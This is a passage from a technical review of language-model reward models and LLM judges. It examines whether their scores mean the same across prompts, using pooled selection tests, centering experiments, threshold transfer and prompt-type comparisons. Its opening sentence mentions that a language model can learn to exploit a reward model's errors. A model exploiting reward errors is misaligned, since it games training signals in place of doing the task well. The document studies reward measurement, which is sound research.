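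Their experiments address a different problem, that a language model can learn to exploit a reward model's errors. With a 2-billion-parameter network, they picked the best of up to 405 responses to each prompt and had a larger reward model judge the picks. The joint model beat a plain Bradley–Terry model and a pair of separately trained models, and its comparison head did about as well alone as when combined with the ratings. They also report that joint training let a 7-billion-parameter model outperform a 70-billion-parameter baseline that used the same ratings. Comparisons can thus improve the features a rating head uses while the ratings keep its zero fixed. A developer could use the comparison head to choose among responses to one prompt and the helpfulness head to filter across prompts.

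### A judge that writes scores and a ranking

A language model that writes its verdict can give ratings and a comparison in the same answer. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe such a judge, which the company Gnani.AI trained for Indian languages and has not released. It reads two responses to a prompt, reasons about them, and writes a helpfulness score for each and a ranking that cannot be a tie. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verdict by

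4 · [correct side] − 1.2 · H₁.₅(d_r) − 0.6 · (H₁(d₁) + H₁(d₂)) − 0.5 · [ranking contradicts scores],

where a bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The errors in the ranking and the two helpfulness scores are d_r, d₁ and d₂. H_δ is the Huber loss, which equals d²/2 for errors up to δ and grows in a straight line after that. A verdict that the software cannot parse gets −8.

Suppose the judge ranks the responses perfectly but scores both two points too high on helpfulness. H₁(2) is 1.5 for each score, so the reward falls by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, from 4 to 2.2. The consistency term does not change, because the inflated scores still agree with the ranking. The anchor therefore comes entirely from the terms that compare each score with its reference.

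The anchor's quality depends on those reference scores. For the Indian-language data, which make up 72 percent of the training examples, Raj and colleagues describe preference labels from Gemini Flash on a seven-point scale but no separate ratings. If they computed the reference scores from those preferences, the anchor would be derived from pairs and would erase differences in level. Even with independent ratings, the judge always sees two responses together, so it may give the same response a higher score when the other response is bad than when it is good.

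Raj and colleagues had another reason for including the calibration terms. In 78 percent of the groups of sampled verdicts, every verdict chose the same side, so a reward for the correct side alone could not distinguish between them, but errors in the scores could. When they used the judge to train a language model, they arranged 16 responses to the same prompt in a ring and compared each with its neighbours, which does not require scores to share a common level across prompts. The judge reached 90.8 on RM-Bench, another within-prompt test, against 87.3 for a 235-billion-parameter judge. They have not checked it against the preferences of people who speak these languages.

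### Comparing responses to different prompts

Comparisons can also determine the relative levels of prompts without any ratings, if some of them cross from one prompt to another. The loss is the usual one with two prompts in it:

L = −log σ( r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂) ),

where the annotator preferred response y₁ to prompt x₁ over response y₂ to prompt x₂. In the two-prompt example, suppose 88 percent of annotators prefer the response rated 3 on prompt A to the response rated 1 on prompt B. This corresponds to a gap of two points, so (a − 0.5) − (b + 0.5) = 2 and a − b = 3. The average ratings, 3.5 and 0.5, also differ by 3.

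The equation fixes the difference between a and b but not their values. Cross-prompt comparisons can give scores a common order and a common unit, in the sense of the first section, but all the scores can still shift by the same constant. Setting a threshold for "acceptable" also requires some good/bad labels. Because only that one constant is missing, labels from a few prompts could determine it for all prompts.

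Sun and colleagues give a separate argument for cross-prompt comparisons, based on annotation errors. They assume that annotators make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in quality. Two random responses to different prompts differ more on average than two responses to the same prompt, because average response quality also varies between prompts. They prove that cross-prompt labels are, on average, at least as accurate as same-prompt labels for a broad class of symmetric, single-peaked quality distributions.

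The size of the advantage depends on the between-prompt share. Suppose an annotator picks the better response with probability σ(Δ), where Δ is the difference in quality, and that quality has a standard deviation of one point within each prompt. Annotators are then right on about 73 percent of same-prompt pairs. On cross-prompt pairs, they are right about 78 percent of the time if quality varies as much between prompts as within them, which is a between-prompt share of one half. The figure falls to about 75 percent with a share of one quarter, as in HelpSteer's ratings, and to the same-prompt figure of 73 percent with a share of zero, as in HelpSteer2's.

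This calculation assumes that people judge a difference of a given size equally well whether or not the prompts match. Sun and colleagues simulated their annotations with a reward model, so their experiments cannot test this assumption. A simulated annotator can always subtract one response's score from another's, but a person comparing a poem with a spreadsheet formula has to decide what the comparison means. If using different prompts shrinks the effective difference Δ by 30 percent, the advantage disappears in the 78 percent case. In the 75 percent case, it disappears with a reduction of 14 percent.

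People can compare responses to different prompts, at least in some form, since the annotators for *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* judged which of two responses better answered its own instruction. Pairing similar prompts should make this easier. RPO, an earlier method that Sun and colleagues discuss, trains language models on comparisons among responses to identical and similar questions, weighting each comparison by similarity. But if comparisons between similar prompts are used to set offsets, poems and spreadsheets may be connected only through a long chain of intermediate prompts, and errors accumulate along it. If each of ten links has an independent error of half a point, the offset between the two ends has an error of about 1.6 points.

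Cross-prompt comparisons remove one fault of absolute ratings. The same person judges both responses, so an annotator's general harshness cancels out, as it does in comparisons within a prompt. A project comparing Korean and English responses would still need bilingual annotators, but it would not have to estimate how harsh each one is. Leniency toward hard prompts does not cancel out, because annotators will probably make the same allowance when they compare a response to a hard prompt with a response to an easy one.

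## Testing whether a score means the same on every prompt

Benchmarks such as RewardBench and RewardBench 2 cannot detect a prompt offset, because they compare responses only within a prompt. A test of comparability has to mix responses to many prompts and judge the outcome by labels that did not come from the reward model.

### Calibration within a prompt

Researchers sometimes call a reward model calibrated, which sounds like a guarantee of comparable scores. Often it is a property of single prompts. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, turned the four scores on each RewardBench 2 prompt into probabilities,

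P(response i is best) = e^(r_i) / Σ_j e^(r_j),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula extended to more than two competitors. They then checked whether responses given a 60 percent probability of being best really were best about 60 percent of the time. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the first response has a probability of 64 percent. With scores of 12, 11, 10 and 9 it has the same 64 percent, so a model could pass this check perfectly with an offset of ten points on half its prompts. The calibration error of 2.76 percent that Peng and colleagues report for WildReward, against 8.81 percent for the rating-trained model ArmoRM, has the same limitation, because they calculated it from score gaps between two responses to one prompt.

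A scorer's benchmark rank is also an unreliable guide to how well it selects responses across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose among nine scorers using half of HelpSteer's validation prompts and tested the choice on the other half. Choosing by the quality of the pooled selection instead of by within-prompt accuracy raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.040 points (95 percent interval 0.007 to 0.079). The gain disappeared when they dropped the 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. Such prompts don't count toward within-prompt accuracy, but a filter still has to keep or discard their responses.

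### Pooled ROC-AUC

The quickest test across prompts is to pool all the responses, divide them into good and bad, and compute the ROC-AUC, which compares every good response with every bad one. HelpSteer's validation set has 378 prompts with four rated responses each, or 1,512 responses, which form 1,142,316 pairs. Only 2,268 of those pairs (378 × 6), or 0.2 percent, share a prompt, so pooled ROC-AUC almost entirely measures comparisons across prompts. If a model's per-prompt offsets are large and arbitrary, the ROC-AUC will be close to 0.5 even when the model ranks the responses to each prompt perfectly.

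A high pooled ROC-AUC is harder to interpret, because a model can reach it by recognising easy prompts. In the example from the section on good/bad labels, a scorer that ignored the responses got 0.80. Anyone reporting a pooled ROC-AUC should also report the model's within-prompt accuracy and the ROC-AUC of a scorer that uses only the prompt.

Overall correlation with human ratings has the same weakness, and *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measures how large it can be. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. Across all responses, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but this fell to 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both. Using the scores to pick the best of four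 responses achieved 21 percent of the improvement over random picking that perfect picking would have achieved.

A formula shows where the 0.47 comes from. Let b_S and b_O be the fractions of the variance in scores and in labels that lie between the prompts' averages. Then

r = √(b_S · b_O) · r_between + √((1 − b_S)(1 − b_O)) · r_within.

Landesberg found b_S = 0.74 and b_O = 0.81. With r = 0.47 and r_within = 0.27, the correlation between prompt averages must be about 0.53, which makes the between-prompt term 0.41 and the within-prompt term 0.06. Nearly nine-tenths of the judge's agreement with the labels is therefore about which prompts get good responses. This agreement is useful for filtering a pool but gives very little help in choosing an answer to one prompt.

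The judge used only about 20 distinct scores, so it tied two-thirds of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. Asking it to compare pairs directly recovered much of the lost information on 7,000 pairs, but in stricter best-of-four tests with a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring. Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 prompts, and all of them had a higher correlation overall than within prompts, from GPT-5.2 (0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts) to Llama-3.3-70B (0.31 and 0.23). He used the reference labels supplied with the dataset, so these figures measure agreement with those labels, which may contain errors.

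The choice of test responses also affects the overall correlation. When he added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the first judge's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82. Recalibrating the five judges' scores with an increasing function fitted to the labels raised the correlation by 23 percent on average and left their choices practically unchanged. An increasing function that is the same for every prompt never reverses the order of two responses, so it can't correct prompt offsets. A higher overall correlation after such recalibration therefore doesn't show that a reward model orders responses across prompts any better.

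### A baseline that uses only the prompt

A prompt-only baseline shows how much of a result comes from recognising prompts. The tester fits a model that predicts the average rating on a prompt without looking at the responses under test. The tester then scores every response to a new prompt with that prompt's predicted average and runs the same test as for the reward model. If the reward model barely does better, its scores appear comparable across prompts mostly because it predicts how difficult each prompt is.

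Hasanaliyev and colleagues, as described in the first section, used a linear model to predict a reward model's own average score instead of the rating. They tested three pairwise-trained reward models. The linear model explained 46 to 59 percent of the variance for the first, 29 to 45 percent for the second, and 22 to 44 percent for the third. Among mathematics prompts alone, it mostly explained less than a tenth of the variance for the second and third, and in one case it did worse than guessing the average. Much of the predictable variation in these two models' offsets therefore comes from the subject of the prompt.

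They used the predictions to send each prompt to whichever of five language models had the best expected score after allowing for its cost, and this worked well. But this routing compares different models on the same prompt, where the offset cancels, so its success doesn't show that scores are comparable across prompts. Predicting a score also doesn't show that its level is right. Testing that requires comparing the predictions with outside labels.

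### Pooled selection with released models

Pooled selection tests whether scores can be used to choose among responses to different prompts. It pools the responses to all prompts, keeps the 30 percent with the highest scores, and averages their outside labels, as in the training experiments. A model fails if the kept responses are hardly better than a random sample, or if a simple rule that raises or lowers all of a prompt's scores by the same amount improves the selection.

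Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran this test on six released reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on pairs and three on ratings. On HelpSteer's validation prompts, random selection gives an average helpfulness of 2.83, and sorting by the human ratings gives 3.73.

They then removed each prompt's general level from the scores, as in the HelpSteer2 training experiment, by subtracting the average score of twelve reference responses written by two small language models. This doesn't change how responses to the same prompt rank. Selection got worse for all six models, though it should have improved if the differences in level between prompts were mostly noise.

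| Reward model | Trained on | Raw scores | After centering | Change (95% interval) | Prompt level only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | pairs | 3.27 | 2.94 | −0.33 (−0.43 to −0.23) | 3.05 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | pairs | 3.24 | 2.98 | −0.26 (−0.38 to −0.17) | 3.15 |
| Tulu-3-8B | pairs | 3.20 | 3.06 | −0.15 (−0.25 to −0.08) | 3.02 |
| ArmoRM-8B | ratings | 3.33 | 3.20 | −0.13 (−0.22 to −0.07) | 3.05 |
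| URM-8B | ratings | 3.28 | 3.13 | −0.15 (−0.23 to −0.07) | 3.08 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 3.31 | 3.25 | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.02) | 3.14 |

The last column is a prompt-only baseline, which uses the reward model's general level for a prompt and ignores differences between that prompt's responses. It comes from a separate run, fitted on half of the prompts and tested on the other half, in which the raw scores did about as well as in the table. The baseline achieves between 40 and 80 percent of each model's improvement over random selection. For the two Skywork models, selecting by the prompt's level alone works better than selecting only by how a response compares with that level, but for the rating-trained models it works worse.

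So the score levels that pairwise training leaves undetermined turned out to be quite useful for selecting responses. With the first Skywork model, centering replaced half of the 454 selected responses. The responses it removed had an average rating of 3.31, while those it added averaged 2.65. Centering lowered the average rating for every model at every retention rate tested, from 10 to 70 percent. Subtracting only part of the reference average didn't help either. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used half of the prompts to choose what fraction to subtract, the chosen fraction was zero in eleven of twelve cases and a tenth in the other.

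It would be going too far to conclude that the offsets were right. Write a score as q + c(x), where q is the response's quality and c(x) is the offset. The average score of the references is q_ref(x) + c(x), with q_ref(x) their average quality, so centering leaves

[q + c(x)] − [q_ref(x) + c(x)] = q − q_ref(x).

Centering removes the offset, but it also removes information about how well small language models handle the prompt. A prompt that they handle well was probably also easy for the model that wrote HelpSteer's responses, so even a reward model with no offset errors would select worse after centering. The experiment shows that the general levels contained more useful information than misleading information, though they may have contained a lot of both.

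The losses depend on which model wrote the references. With six references from a third small model, Phi-3.5-mini, the losses shrank to between 0.02 and 0.26 points, and the smallest was no longer distinguishable from zero. References from a much stronger model would make a cleaner test. If that model answered every prompt about equally well, q_ref(x) would be nearly constant, and subtracting the average would remove little besides the offset.

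Selecting by raw score worked slightly better with the rating-trained models, with an average of 3.31 against 3.24 for the pairwise-trained ones. But the training data for ArmoRM and DPA included HelpSteer's ratings, and the test uses ratings from the same project. URM's training data did not include them, and URM is level with the best pairwise-trained model. The six models also differ in base model and in the amount and kind of training data, so the earlier experiment with correct, permuted and omitted means is still better evidence that rating levels help.

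WildReward-8B, which was trained for comparability, reached 3.24 with raw scores and lost 0.165 points after centering. Both figures were within the range of the other models. Of the two closed judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 3.23 and lost 0.10, and Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 3.26 and lost 0.22. Sonnet gave tied scores to 36 percent of the pairs of responses to the same prompt, yet its pooled selection was as good as a typical reward model's, which is the reverse of Landesberg's finding.

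### What remains to be gained

The shortfall from 3.73 comes partly from comparing prompts badly and partly from ordering each prompt's responses badly. The first part is how much the result would improve if someone who knew all the ratings chose how many responses to keep from each prompt, but still had to take them in the reward model's order. The second part is the shortfall that would remain. Across the six models, comparing prompts badly lost 0.36 to 0.48 points, while ordering responses badly lost only 0.04 to 0.06. All three rating-trained models lost less from comparing prompts badly (0.36 to 0.42) than any of the pairwise-trained ones (0.43 to 0.48), though the ranges nearly touch.

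Nobody could recover all of the first part, because each HelpSteer response has only one rating, and some prompts have high ratings because their annotators were lenient or by chance. Still, nearly all the room for improvement is in the part of the score that within-prompt benchmarks do not measure.

A score that means the same on every prompt may not be easy to achieve. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted several corrections on half of the prompts, including one that gave separate weights to the reference average and to the difference between the response's score and that average. On the other half, none of the corrections clearly beat the raw scores. With 189 prompts for fitting, they could have missed a modest improvement.

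### Selection without human ratings

Human ratings are an imperfect standard, because annotators grade more leniently on hard prompts and a reward model can learn that leniency. Two further tests used labels other than human ratings.

In the first, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used their program-checked responses to the IFEval prompts. Centering lowered the fraction of selected responses that passed the check by 6 to 11 percentage points, and every interval for the change was below zero. So the general levels were useful here too, and annotator leniency does not affect whether a response passes the check. The contrast between the two kinds of training did not reappear, since the pairwise-trained models lost 9 or 10 points each and the rating-trained ones lost 6, 10 and 11.

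The second test pooled eight summaries of each of 500 news articles and labeled each summary with the fraction of the important facts it contained. Centering clearly hurt four of the six models, by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and made no detectable difference to Tulu-3 and ArmoRM. Both tests narrow "quality" to one thing that is easy to count, so neither can settle whether a good poem and a good proof deserve the same score.

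### Moving a threshold to new data

Pooled selection always keeps the same fraction of responses, so shifting all the scores equally doesn't change the result, but it can change how many responses pass a fixed threshold. Peng and colleagues want comparable scores partly so that one threshold can filter out unacceptable responses in any context, but their ROC-AUC test cannot show whether a threshold does this.

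To test a threshold, researchers set it on one dataset, apply it to another, and check how many responses pass and how good they are. The threshold fails if either figure changes by more than the difference in the responses justifies. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set each model's threshold to keep about 30 percent of the responses on half of the HelpSteer prompts. These thresholds kept 26 to 35 percent on the other half, but far more on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. The ranges in the table include the results from starting with either half.

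| Reward model | Trained on | Kept on HelpSteer2 | Kept responses rated below 2, starting half | Kept responses rated below 2, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | pairs | 46–49% | 0.4–2.2% | 4.0–4.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | pairs | 32–33% | 0.9–3.1% | 3.5–3.6% |
| Tulu-3-8B | pairs | 49–50% | 0.4–2.6% | 6.6–6.7% |
| ArmoRM-8B | ratings | 53–57% | 0.4–1.8% | 4.4–4.5% |
| URM-8B | ratings | 57–60% | 1.3–2.2% | 3.4–3.8% |
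| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 54–57% | 0.4–1.7% | 8.0–8.5% |

Some increase would be right, because HelpSteer2's ratings have a slightly higher average and a wider spread. If both sets of ratings followed a bell curve, about 37 percent of HelpSteer2's responses would be above 3.3, compared with 30 percent of HelpSteer's. This estimate is crude, since the scale stops at 4 and the two datasets had different annotators, but it suggests that 57 percent is a real failure and 32 percent is about right.

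The rating-trained models, whose scores have an anchored zero, drifted the most. The one model whose threshold held was trained on pairs. Three models of each kind are too few to establish a rule, and training on ratings surely doesn't cause drift as such. But shrinkage may contribute. A model that predicts expected ratings gives scores that lie close together, so a small shift in all of them moves many responses across the threshold. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 and all rise by 0.25, the fraction above a threshold can go from 30 to 54 percent.

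Whether the drift matters depends on what the threshold is for. The average rating of the kept responses hardly changed, ranging from 3.17 to 3.38 on the starting halves and from 3.19 to 3.39 on HelpSteer2. Someone collecting training data of a certain average quality would have got it, in twice the expected quantity. The threshold worked less well for filtering out bad responses. With DPA, the share of passing responses rated below 2 rose from under 2 percent to over 8 percent. HelpSteer2 contains more bad responses to begin with, but a filter should still keep them out.

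### Ratings by type of prompt

The most direct test of whether scores put responses to different prompts in a common order is to group the prompts by type, such as code and chat or short and long, and compare the average ratings of responses with the same score. If responses scoring 3 have an average rating of 3.1 on short prompts and 2.6 on long ones, then scores at that level are half a point too high on long prompts relative to short ones.

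The test has to compare the ratings of responses with the same score, rather than the scores of responses with the same rating, because ratings contain noise. On a type of prompt where good responses are rare, more of the responses rated 4 are really 3s that were rated too high, so even a perfect score would average lower among the 4s on that type.

Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for a fair common scale. The reward model described earlier could judge recipes well but tax advice badly, so it gave every tax answer a score near the average. The tax answers it scores 3.0 do have an average rating of 3.0, so it passes the test, but it still scores a typical excellent tax answer below a typical excellent recipe.

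Modrzejewski and Radzikowski made a coarser comparison of average scores and human ratings on longer and shorter prompts. On the 356 single-turn prompts in HelpSteer2's validation set, all seventeen released scorers they tested gave lower scores on the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, and the difference was clear for fifteen of them. The human ratings differed by 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.08, so people saw no clear difference in quality. For ten of the seventeen scorers, the gap in scores was clearly larger than the gap in human ratings.

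Training on ratings did not help here either. Scores on long prompts were lower by 0.31 to 0.39 standard deviations for the three rating-trained models and by 0.17 to 0.25 for the three pairwise-trained ones. When the researchers included multi-turn conversations, which make up most of the longer half, the gaps grew to between 0.40 and 0.65 for the pairwise-trained models. Among the rating-trained models, the gap fell below 0.3 for ArmoRM and URM but rose to 0.62 for DPA. Balanced splits by topic changed the average score by less than 0.15, so not every way of dividing the prompts reveals a problem.

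When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, eleven of the seventeen scorers still gave clearly lower scores to responses originally paired with longer prompts. Something in those responses must therefore contribute to the lower scores, and the length of the prompt itself may not be the cause. Showing annotators two responses side by side may also have hidden real differences between HelpSteer2's prompts, in which case some of the scorers' gap could be justified.

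### How much the scores vary between prompts

Every scorer in the audit has a higher between-prompt share than the human ratings do, which is another warning sign. On HelpSteer2, the human share is about zero, while the pairwise-trained models have shares of 0.45 to 0.64 and the rating-trained models 0.34 to 0.57. On HelpSteer, the human share is 0.26, while the pairwise-trained models have shares of 0.56 to 0.65 and the rating-trained models 0.45 to 0.58. The two Claude judges have shares of about half or somewhat more on both datasets.

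A high share is only a reason to look further. A scorer that barely distinguishes between responses to one prompt will have a high share even if its offsets are correct. Stretching the scale changes the share without changing any selection, as happened with the LLM judges' crowded scores. Noise in human ratings lowers their share, unless one lenient or severe annotator rated all of a prompt's responses.

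A more informative test is whether a prompt's average model score agrees with its average human rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split each HelpSteer prompt's four responses into two halves and correlated a reward model's average score on one half with the average human rating on the other. Using different responses for the two averages prevents the model from getting credit for judging particular responses well. The correlations were 0.22 to 0.31, not far below the 0.38 between human ratings on the two halves. On HelpSteer2, both the model-human and human-human correlations were close to zero, even though the models' scores still varied a great deal between prompts.

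Replacing every HelpSteer prompt with the same generic instruction helps to separate useful variation in scores from the rest. The scores still clustered strongly by original prompt, because responses to the same question resemble each other. But the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average rating, which had been 0.40 to 0.58 when both averages covered all four responses, fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Clustering alone therefore doesn't show that a prompt's average score tracks its average rating. The useful part of the average score comes from how well the responses fit what the prompt asked for.

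### Comparing models on different prompts

Comparing average scores over different sets of prompts is the most demanding use in the first section's table. To test it, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski divided HelpSteer2's single-turn prompts in half by length and again by topic, which gave four overlapping parts. They assigned one part at random to each of five small language models, so at least two models always shared a part. They made twenty such assignments and counted how often the ranking by average score differed from the ranking on all the prompts. The ranking never differed with Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, the same pairwise-trained model whose threshold held. It differed 7 and 8 times with the other two pairwise-trained models, and 8, 11 and 12 times with the rating-trained ones.

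Rankings would change somewhat even with a perfectly comparable score, because a language model that happens to get the harder prompts should do worse. Subtracting reference averages did not clearly bring the rankings closer to a 70-billion-parameter judge's ranking on all the prompts.

### Training on the selected data

A developer who filters data cares more about the model trained on the kept set than about the set's average rating. In a preliminary attempt to measure the effect on the trained model, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a pool of training data once by raw scores and once by centered scores, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each set using direct preference optimization. The two sets shared a little under half of their contents.

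Judges found no difference between the resulting models, preferring one to the other 51 percent of the time, with intervals that included 50. But each trained model also won only 50 to 51 percent of its comparisons against the model it started from. Since the training produced no improvement that the judges could detect, the experiment was unlikely to show whether one dataset was better than the other. The judges were also inconsistent. In one version of the experiment, the more consistent of the two gave the same verdict in both orders of presentation on only about a quarter of the prompts. Raising the average rating of the selected responses by a tenth of a point may improve the model trained on them, but nobody has yet measured by how much.
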